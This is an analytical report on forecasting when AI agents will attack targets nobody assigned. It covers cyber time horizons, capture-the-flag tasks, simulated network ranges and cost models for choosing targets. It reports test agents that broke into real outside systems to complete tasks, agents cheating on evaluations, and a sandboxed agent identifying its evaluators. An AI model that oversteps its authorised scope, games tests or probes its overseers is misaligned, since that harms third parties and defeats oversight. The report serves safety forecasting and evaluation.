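# Forecasting when AI agents will find and attack targets no one assigned

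## What it means for an agent to choose its own target

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. A person gives it the task, and the agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next step until it finishes or gives up. The strongest agents of 2026 can find flaws in software and carry out most stages of an attack on a computer network with little human help. Whether such an agent will attack a target nobody gave it depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do.

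News reports sometimes call attacks of this kind "unprompted", which can mean either that the agent had no assignment or only that nobody told it to attack that target. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Out-Law News, in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, quoted the institute using the word, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) has the phrase "without specific prompting". The word is accurate in the sense that nobody told the agents to deceive anyone or to go after a real person. But AISI had told them to solve a hacking challenge, and it says they took these actions in order to solve it. Someone who reads "unprompted" in a headline may well picture an agent that attacked without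 any such assignment, which would be a different event with a different explanation. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior", which at least conveys that someone made a request and the agent pursued it by means that person never wanted.

### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, so no fix exists. The glossary entry *zero day attack*, from the US standards agency NIST, also includes flaws in hardware and firmware. According to *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide for businesses from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a zero-day could then sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds, but once a flaw becomes public, people build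 reusable attacks that less skilled attackers can use. Many intrusions need no software flaw, because the attacker can log in with a default password that was never changed.

The same guide divides an attack into four stages. Suppose the victim is a small shop that sells bicycle parts through its own website. In the survey stage, which security workers usually call reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which systems, people and weaknesses exist, such as what software runs the site and who works there. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, perhaps by reaching a login page or emailing an employee. The breach is the unauthorised entry. In the last stage, which the NCSC calls "affect", the attacker does what they came to do, such as copying the customer list, and often moves from the first machine to others. Persistent attackers repeat these stages many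 times.

The four stages start with a survey of a target that has already been chosen, so an agent could master all four without ever picking a victim. An attacker inside one system can also choose a new target each time it sees a way into the next, so an agent with an assigned target can end up with one that no one assigned. The NCSC's distinction between "targeted" and "un-targeted" attacks depends on whether the attacker cares who the victim is, which is a separate question. A criminal who sends the same fake bank email to a million people has made an un-targeted attack, even though a person directed it.

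Evaluators measure these skills in two main settings. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), testers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a target system, and the agent must break in and retrieve it. Testers usually let the agent choose its method, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. A cyber range is a larger test in which the agent must carry out many connected steps on a simulated network that resembles a real one. Testers supply the goal in both settings. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review for US policymakers, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cybersecurity capabilities.

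### Four levels of target choice

Attacks by agents fall into four levels, according to how much of the decision came from a person. This scale was created for this report to compare cases and is not an established standard. The bicycle shop example can illustrate all four levels.

The shop's owner gives an agent the website's address and asks it to break in, to see whether a criminal could. This is a directed attack because a person chose both the aim and the target. It would still be a directed attack if a thief had given the same instruction, since the level depends on who made those choices, not on whether they had the right to.

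Now a thief asks an agent to collect card numbers from any small online shops it can get into. The agent searches, compares what it finds and settles on the bicycle shop. This is delegated target choice, because a person set an offensive aim and left the choice of victim to the agent.

In the third version, the owner again asks for a test of the website and has put a file there for the agent to retrieve as proof of entry. The agent cannot reach the file. It works out that a separate company holds the shop's backups, and it breaks into that company's systems to get a copy of the file. This is out-of-scope targeting, in which an agent with an assigned task attacks a system that nobody assigned or authorised.

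Finally, the owner asks an agent to check the website for broken links and missing pictures. Some of the pictures are on a supplier's locked server, and the agent breaks in to fetch them. Nobody gave it any offensive task, so this is self-initiated targeting. An agent could reach this level without malice or any goal beyond the routine task it was given.

The hardest distinction to draw is between delegated target choice and out-of-scope targeting, because people rarely spell out every limit. Anthropic's test prompt did not limit where its models could look for the flag, and AISI had not told its agents to keep their attacks off the open internet. On this scale, silence does not count as authorisation, though one could argue that it leaves the choice to the agent. This is because delegation requires a person who means to delegate, and nobody at either organisation meant real companies to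 be possible targets. What the agent had reason to believe is relevant to why it attacked, but does not change the level.

How much of the work an agent does unaided is also separate from who chooses its targets. Threat Beat's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which would run whole campaigns independently and as skillfully as the best criminal and state hackers. An agent could meet that description even if a person chose every target.

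### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition from philosophers, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Propensity is how often a model does something of its own accord in a given situation. Opportunity is the access, time and lack of safeguards that let it act.

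In 2016, the NCSC used a similar trio to explain human attackers: their capabilities, their motivation and the opportunities that victims present. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts its evidence about agents inside AI companies under means, motive and opportunity. Propensity is a more modest term than motive because it is a frequency, which testers can measure, and it leaves open whether anything in the model resembles a wish.

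Capability and propensity also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing. There the probability that a model succeeds at a task is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness with which success depends on the gap between them, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

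σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is now likely only while the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A security tester works between limits of this kind: too timid, and it never tries the door the owner asked it to try; too pushy, and it carries on through the neighbour's. If u goes to infinity the formula turns back into the one for capability, a trait of which a model cannot have too much.

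In tests on six families of language models, the two measurements together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The propensities tested included risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The result supports the distinction but does not give a rate for attacks.

At the bicycle shop, a highly capable agent might be able to break into the backup company's server within an hour, but instead report that it could not find the file on the website and stop. A weak agent might immediately try to break into the server with a list of old passwords and fail, doing no damage despite its worse disposition. If the owner has connected the agent only to the shop's website, neither agent can reach the backup company, whatever its skill or inclination. So an observer who knows only that no outside system was harmed cannot tell which agent was at work.

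In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test. They built 30 web-security tasks in which the agent can capture the flag only by crossing a limit, and ran eight models on each task, once with the limit stated and once with no limit. The success rate with no limit measures capability. When the limit is stated, every captured flag proves a violation, but an agent can also cross the limit and still fail to capture the flag. An AI judge therefore read the full record of every failed run and found 331 violations that a count of captured flags would have missed.

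The eight models' capability scores ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the share of runs that stayed within the limits ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. The two measures did not consistently rise or fall together. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than its Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying within the limits. The violation rates are high partly because the tasks were designed with no permitted way to finish, and Caldwell and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for work where a permitted way exists. Some of the forbidden steps also took place within the client's own systems, such as reassigning a restricted helpdesk ticket, which is less serious than breaking into a stranger's server.

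The three quantities partly depend on one another. A more capable agent sees more routes to its goal, including forbidden ones, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. Propensity also changes with the setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when agents deal with unknown outside parties, conditions keep changing, so earlier results go out of date and the organisation has to rely on what it knows about capability. Forecasters of agent attacks are in a similar position, because they have plenty of evidence about capability but little about propensity.

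### Why tests run without safeguards

AI companies add cyber classifiers to their released models. These filters detect and block patterns of misuse, such as a request to write malware. Capability testers often switch them off, because a filter that stopped an attack halfway would hide what the model could do. The testers worry more about underestimating risk than overestimating it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests can understate real risk when they fail to draw out a model's full ability, and outside groups have reportedly found greater cyber skills in some models than pre-release testing had shown.

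Switching off a classifier gives a model more opportunity to attack but doesn't change its disposition, so an attack in such a test is evidence that the model will attack when nothing blocks it. The rate of attacks in the test doesn't carry over to the public product, however, because Anthropic holds that the safeguards on its generally available models would have stopped the attacks its test models made. Nor does a filtered product's clean record show that the underlying model is well behaved, since the filter may have blocked its attacks.

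Unlike classifiers, refusal training changes the model itself. Anthropic's test models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. OpenAI (2026) describes its test models as having "reduced cyber refusals", and its test prompted them to pursue advanced exploitation. OpenAI's testers had therefore increased the models' willingness to attack as well as their opportunity, so the results are weaker evidence of how a released version would behave. The summer's disclosures are not comparable on this point, although press coverage tended to group them together.

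Unfiltered agents are also used outside tests. AISI warned after its own incident that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, where the public safeguards may be absent. Attackers can also run an openly downloadable model on their own machines, where no company's filters apply.

### The cases and the questions

Four questions apply to each of the eight cases below: who set the aim, who chose the target, what skill the attack took, and what made the agent willing to carry it out.

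Three of the cases are mainly evidence of skill. The first covers capture-the-flag tasks and the cyber time horizon (the length of security task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate). The second covers runs on simulated networks, and the third covers the discovery of unknown software flaws by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The fourth case, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, is a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Agents did most of the work in that campaign, but people had chosen the targets.

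The next cases are the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in the summer of 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets; four intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models, one of which Anthropic (2026) found in a later search of its records; and the AISI agents' attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. Testers had assigned an offensive task in all of them, so the question of willingness depends on what the agents thought the task allowed and whether they knew the targets were real. The eighth case is the set of simulations built to measure willingness directly. Researchers can vary the situation in a simulation and count the outcomes, but an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

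## Capture-the-flag tasks and the cyber time horizon

AISI grades its capture-the-flag tasks by the experience they demand, and its expert level corresponds to ten or more years of security work. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at that level. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI. Such success rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers chose, and they stop being useful once models solve nearly all of the tasks. Evaluators have therefore turned to the cyber time horizon, which converts success rates into hours of human work.

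### Computing a time horizon

METR devised the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, carried it over to hacking. Evaluators collect tasks of very different lengths and establish how long each one takes a human expert, either by timing people or by asking experts for an estimate. They then run a model on every task and record its successes and failures. Models usually do better on tasks that people finish quickly, so the evaluators can fit a falling curve to the results:

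p(t) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t)).

Here p(t) is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes an expert time t. The number β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve from the capability formula in the previous section. When t equals H, the model succeeds half the time, so H is its 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes changes the input to σ by the same amount as going from 5 hours to 10 hours.

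When β = 0.69, a model's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If such a model has H = 60 minutes, its odds are even on a 60-minute task, two to one on a 30-minute task (a 67% success rate), and four to one on a 15-minute task (80%). Its 50% horizon is therefore 60 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which success level each one used.

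To get a trend, evaluators repeat this for models with different release dates and fit an exponential,

H(d) = H₀ · 2^(d/T),

where d is the number of months since the first model came out and T is the doubling time. If the imaginary model has a successor ten months later with an 80% horizon of 60 minutes instead of 15, the horizon has doubled twice and T is five months. With many models, the evaluators plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date, draw the best straight line and read T off its slope. They usually include only frontier models, meaning those that were the most capable when they came out.

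A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish an hour's worth of human work in five minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against reading the horizon as how long an agent can work unattended.

### Results from three studies

Peters tested models released over about five years on five sets of tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. In July 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters called the study a "rough research note" and listed its main weaknesses in a later plan for a larger study: each model got one try at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the long tasks came from CTF competitions.

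AISI's series uses its own suite of narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a compiled program does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the series uses the stricter 80% level and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

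In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend. In May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published the other large study in 2026. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the study covered seven benchmarks, and the researchers also built a new dataset of 291 tasks. Ten security professionals helped set the human completion times for those tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours.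 GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 30 seconds. That is an increase of about 360-fold, or eight and a half doublings in seven years, which fits the study's long-run doubling time of 9.8 months. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 5.7 months.

| Estimate | Success level | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
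| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The recent estimates of the doubling time agree fairly well, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. The horizons agree much less. Peters found 6 minutes in mid-2025, while Lyptus Research found three hours for models from early 2026. A 6-minute horizon that doubled every five months would still have been under half an hour by then. Most of the difference must therefore come from the choice of tasks, the human times and the way the models were run. In a discussion of the first study, Peters accepted that the human times from Cybench, a set of competition tasks, were hard to compare with others, and that this could be a significant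 reason for the short horizons. The growth rate within each study deserves some trust, but combining horizons from different studies would give a misleading trend.

### How the token budget changes the result

An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was on the right path. Evaluators used to worry little about this because older models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. Together with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, AISI gave models far larger token budgets than usual and found that they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about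 $10 on average and always less than $60.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which more tokens stop helping. They used AISI's data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five runs on each of 71 CTF tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens. They treated a model as having levelled off if, at the cap, its success rate was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten had levelled off, so even with this generous cap, the measured success rates are only a lower bound on what the models could do.

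McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of the five runs, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach, solved those tasks more consistently and used fewer output tokens. The gains in reach and consistency were largest on the hardest tasks.

A fixed token budget especially distorts the time horizon, because long tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

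AISI measured the effect by computing 80% horizons at several token budgets. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models from the preceding year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double it every 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure warrants some caution because it is probably an extrapolation from the fitted curve. The longest task in AISI's suite in May took 12 hours.

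Lyptus Research found an effect of similar size when it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, and the 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. That procedure can only raise a score, and some of the gain may come from the second try rather than the extra tokens. AISI's comparison does not have this problem, because it counts the runs that had already succeeded by each point.

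So a model's cyber time horizon depends on the budget it is given. METR (2026) discusses an alternative, which is to compare what humans and agents achieve for the same money. METR expects that on most tasks today, returns on extra spending diminish sooner for agents than for people.

### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download open-weight models, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is roughly the time before a given level of skill becomes available without safeguards.

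In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The upper end of AISI's range comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 did less well.

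Other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus Research found that GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That equals the firm's recent doubling time, so GLM-5's time horizon was about half theirs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of half a year. CAISI's comparison covers general ability, not only hacking.

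In the newest estimate, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 behind the best closed models by 6 to 7 months on Cyber ECI, the research group's index of cyber skill. That gap is longer than the 4 months AISI found on narrow tasks, but the two measures differ too much to show that the gap has widened. AISI had warned in July that open models might not reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

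Open models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A person who wants to run many agents for a long time may care more about the difference in price than about a few months' difference in skill.

The lag also matters for detection. Anthropic searched its records after its own tests, but no company would have a record to search if an agent on a private computer attacked a system its user had never mentioned.

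### Weak points in the method

The human times are the least certain input. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for its six longest tasks. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. If the proportional error grew with task length, the trend would be distorted too.

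The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Agents fail at some tasks that people do quickly. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

A more immediate problem is that the best models now solve nearly all the tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without failures on long tasks, evaluators can't estimate the task length at which success rates fall, and the horizon could lie almost anywhere above the longest task. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. High scores can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that near-perfect scores on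 older benchmarks had obscured how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which newer tests revealed.

CTFs are also easier than real attacks in some respects. Designers build each task to be solvable, so the agent can assume a way in exists and keep looking. In AISI's high-budget runs, the agent also learned whether it had succeeded. AISI collected no runs without that feedback, so nobody knows how much it helped. No defender watches for the intrusion or shuts the agent out. RAND, a US research organisation, adds in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests of offence alone leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. RAND still found that publicly available agents let beginners solve hard CTFs that they could not solve with the chatbots of 2025.

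These objections were stronger before December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every run they completed, both OpenAI models got through a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in.

Finally, an agent can capture a flag without using the skill the task was meant to test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a capability score, and it suggests that some agents will leave the intended route when another one leads to the flag.

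### Why a CTF cannot measure target choice

In a CTF, the testers set the aim and name the target, so every task is a directed attack. When evaluators time a human expert, the expert already has the target and only has to break in. A 14-hour horizon therefore includes no time for deciding whom to attack, and the formula used to calculate it has no term for who owns the system.

Testers could put ten machines into the task and let the agent pick one. This would measure how well the agent finds the weakest machine. But the testers would have approved all ten, so the agent's choice would not show whether it would attack a system that nobody had approved.

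Longer horizons make straying more dangerous. An agent that strays towards a stranger's server will usually fail to break in if its horizon is 6 minutes, but may well succeed if it is 14 hours. A larger token budget also gives it more steps in which to stray. How often it strays depends on its propensity to do so, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop ran the security test as a CTF, with the file on the website as the flag. One agent finds the file there, and another breaks into the backup company and takes a copy. Both submit the correct flag and get full marks.

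## Simulated networks and the test of reconnaissance

Even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation. An intruder in a company network has to carry out dozens of connected steps across many machines, and cyber ranges test whether an agent can do the same. They also test reconnaissance, because the agent has to find out what is on the network before it can attack anything.

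### AISI's first two ranges

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts inside the network but, as The Decoder reports, without login credentials. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI's experts laid out a route in advance and planted vulnerabilities along it. The route has 32 steps and starts with reconnaissance.

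A run's score is the number of steps the agent completes. Each step depends on earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck at step 11 gets no credit for skills it would have needed at step 20. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the agent learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no sign of partial progress. AISI's first study of the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack. AISI has since raised its estimate to 20 hours.

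The other range, Cooling Tower, tests agents on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Part of the route goes through ordinary office IT, so an agent can fail there without showing what it could do to the equipment.

### Newer models and larger budgets

AISI's first study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at that budget. An operator could get this gain by spending more money, without any special skill.

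The gains followed a logarithmic curve. If n is the budget in millions of tokens, the average number of steps is roughly

S(n) = S₁₀ + k · log₁₀(n/10),

where S₁₀ is the average at 10 million tokens and k is the number of steps that each tenfold increase adds. For Opus 4.6, S₁₀ was 9.8. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the model's average at 100 million tokens as 16, so k is about 6. If the curve continued, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. At the $85 that AISI paid for a 100-million-token run, that would cost about $34,000.

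Even this figure is probably too low, because the later steps take longer. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32. That is about 16 minutes per step for the first 22 steps and 48 minutes per step for the last ten.

Cooling Tower was harder for these models. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

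### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 came out, AISI reported that a better model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Getting these results from Opus 4.6 with a larger budget would have been very expensive. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the office IT.

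Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier Digital Watch report, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, put GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10 on that range, with no success on Cooling Tower.

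Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones, because an agent that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%. The newer model's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, since no earlier model had finished that range.

Open-weight models did not get as far. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

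How far a model gets also depends on the network. Opus 4.6 got only halfway through The Last Ones on average, but in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a team of agents running the same model took over both networks it attacked when nobody opposed it. Those two networks contained traces of earlier break-ins, and their weaknesses included default passwords and passwords reused across services.

More recent agents have also done well against industrial equipment. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised system at the network's edge, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

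### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts of the network, for corporate work, management and research. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that automatically guards individual machines. AISI planted no route through the network. It told the agents to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no other guidance.

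GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. By the calculation used above for ten attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success rate on this range above 73%.

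GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73 million tokens, fewer than Opus 4.6 had used to get halfway through The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

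The agents also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, where an agent could always find a planted weakness by looking in the right place. They formed hypotheses about the guarded services, ran experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, which makes the result harder to interpret. They still had no login credentials, but AISI likens them to an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

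### Mapping a network and searching for a target

Reconnaissance covers two different skills. One is mapping a network that the agent is already in or has been told to attack. At the bicycle shop, an agent with access to the website's server might discover that the server connects to a stock database and a payment system. The other is searching the internet for a target worth attacking. The thief's agent starts with every small shop on the internet, and nobody has told it where a shop's network ends or that a way in exists. It has to judge which shops store card numbers, which look easy to enter and which are worth the effort.

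The ranges provide evidence about agents' ability to map a network. To complete The Last Ones, an agent must find its way around 20 unfamiliar machines, and on Zero Energy the two Astra models found routes that the designers had not placed there. But the scores combine mapping with breaking in, so an agent that maps the network perfectly but can't break into the first machine scores the same as one that never found a way in. Testers could separate the two skills by asking the agent for its map before it attacks. They know what is on the network, so they could count how many machines the agent found and how many of the weaknesses it listed were real.

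None of these tests measures the search for a target, because the testers supplied the network each time, as they do in a CTF. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that AISI published in April 2026. Its engineers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) on AISI's research platform to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was one agent in one environment, and it wasn't looking for a target to attack. Yet an agent needs much the same skill to stray from an assigned target to an unassigned one. The agent that broke into the bicycle shop's backup company found it through clues in the shop's own systems, without searching the whole internet.

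Finding weak targets can matter as much as skill at breaking in. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 small shops have a weakness an agent can use, and that each attempted break-in costs $85, the price of AISI's runs with Opus 4.6. An agent that attacks shops at random succeeds once in 50 attempts, which costs $4,250 per success. If it first surveys all the shops and picks out 100 that include 16 of the weak ones, the cost falls to about $530 per success, plus the cost of the survey. The agent then needs about one-eighth as many attempts per success, without getting any better at breaking in. Careful target selection is less necessary when attempts are cheap. At V4-Pro's price of $1.19 per attempt, random attacks would cost only about $60 per success, provided that model could exploit the weaknesses.

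Reports of real attacks suggest that finding an easy target is often enough. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were using agent software originally meant for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of the test agents that reached real systems over the summer got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. An agent needs far less skill for that than for Zero Energy, but it has to come across the right system.

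Testing open-world search directly would be risky, because the agent would have to examine systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. AISI gave the agents in its own incident internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened that access and added live monitoring. Zero Energy ran with the internet switched off. Testers could instead build a large imitation of the internet, but they would have to decide in advance which targets were worth attacking, and the agent might realise that it was being tested.

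### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy has defensive software, but no security team watches the network or responds to an intrusion. If one did, the length of an attack would matter much more. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. An attack that lasted 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would go unnoticed with probability 0.95^15.4, or about 45%. For GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, the probability would be 11%. Both models have a perfect record on the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be four times as likely to finish unnoticed against this team. An agent that was trying to hide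 might well work more slowly.

Zero Energy also differs from a typical company in other ways, not all of which make it easier to attack. It has no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. However, Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve the agents' results.

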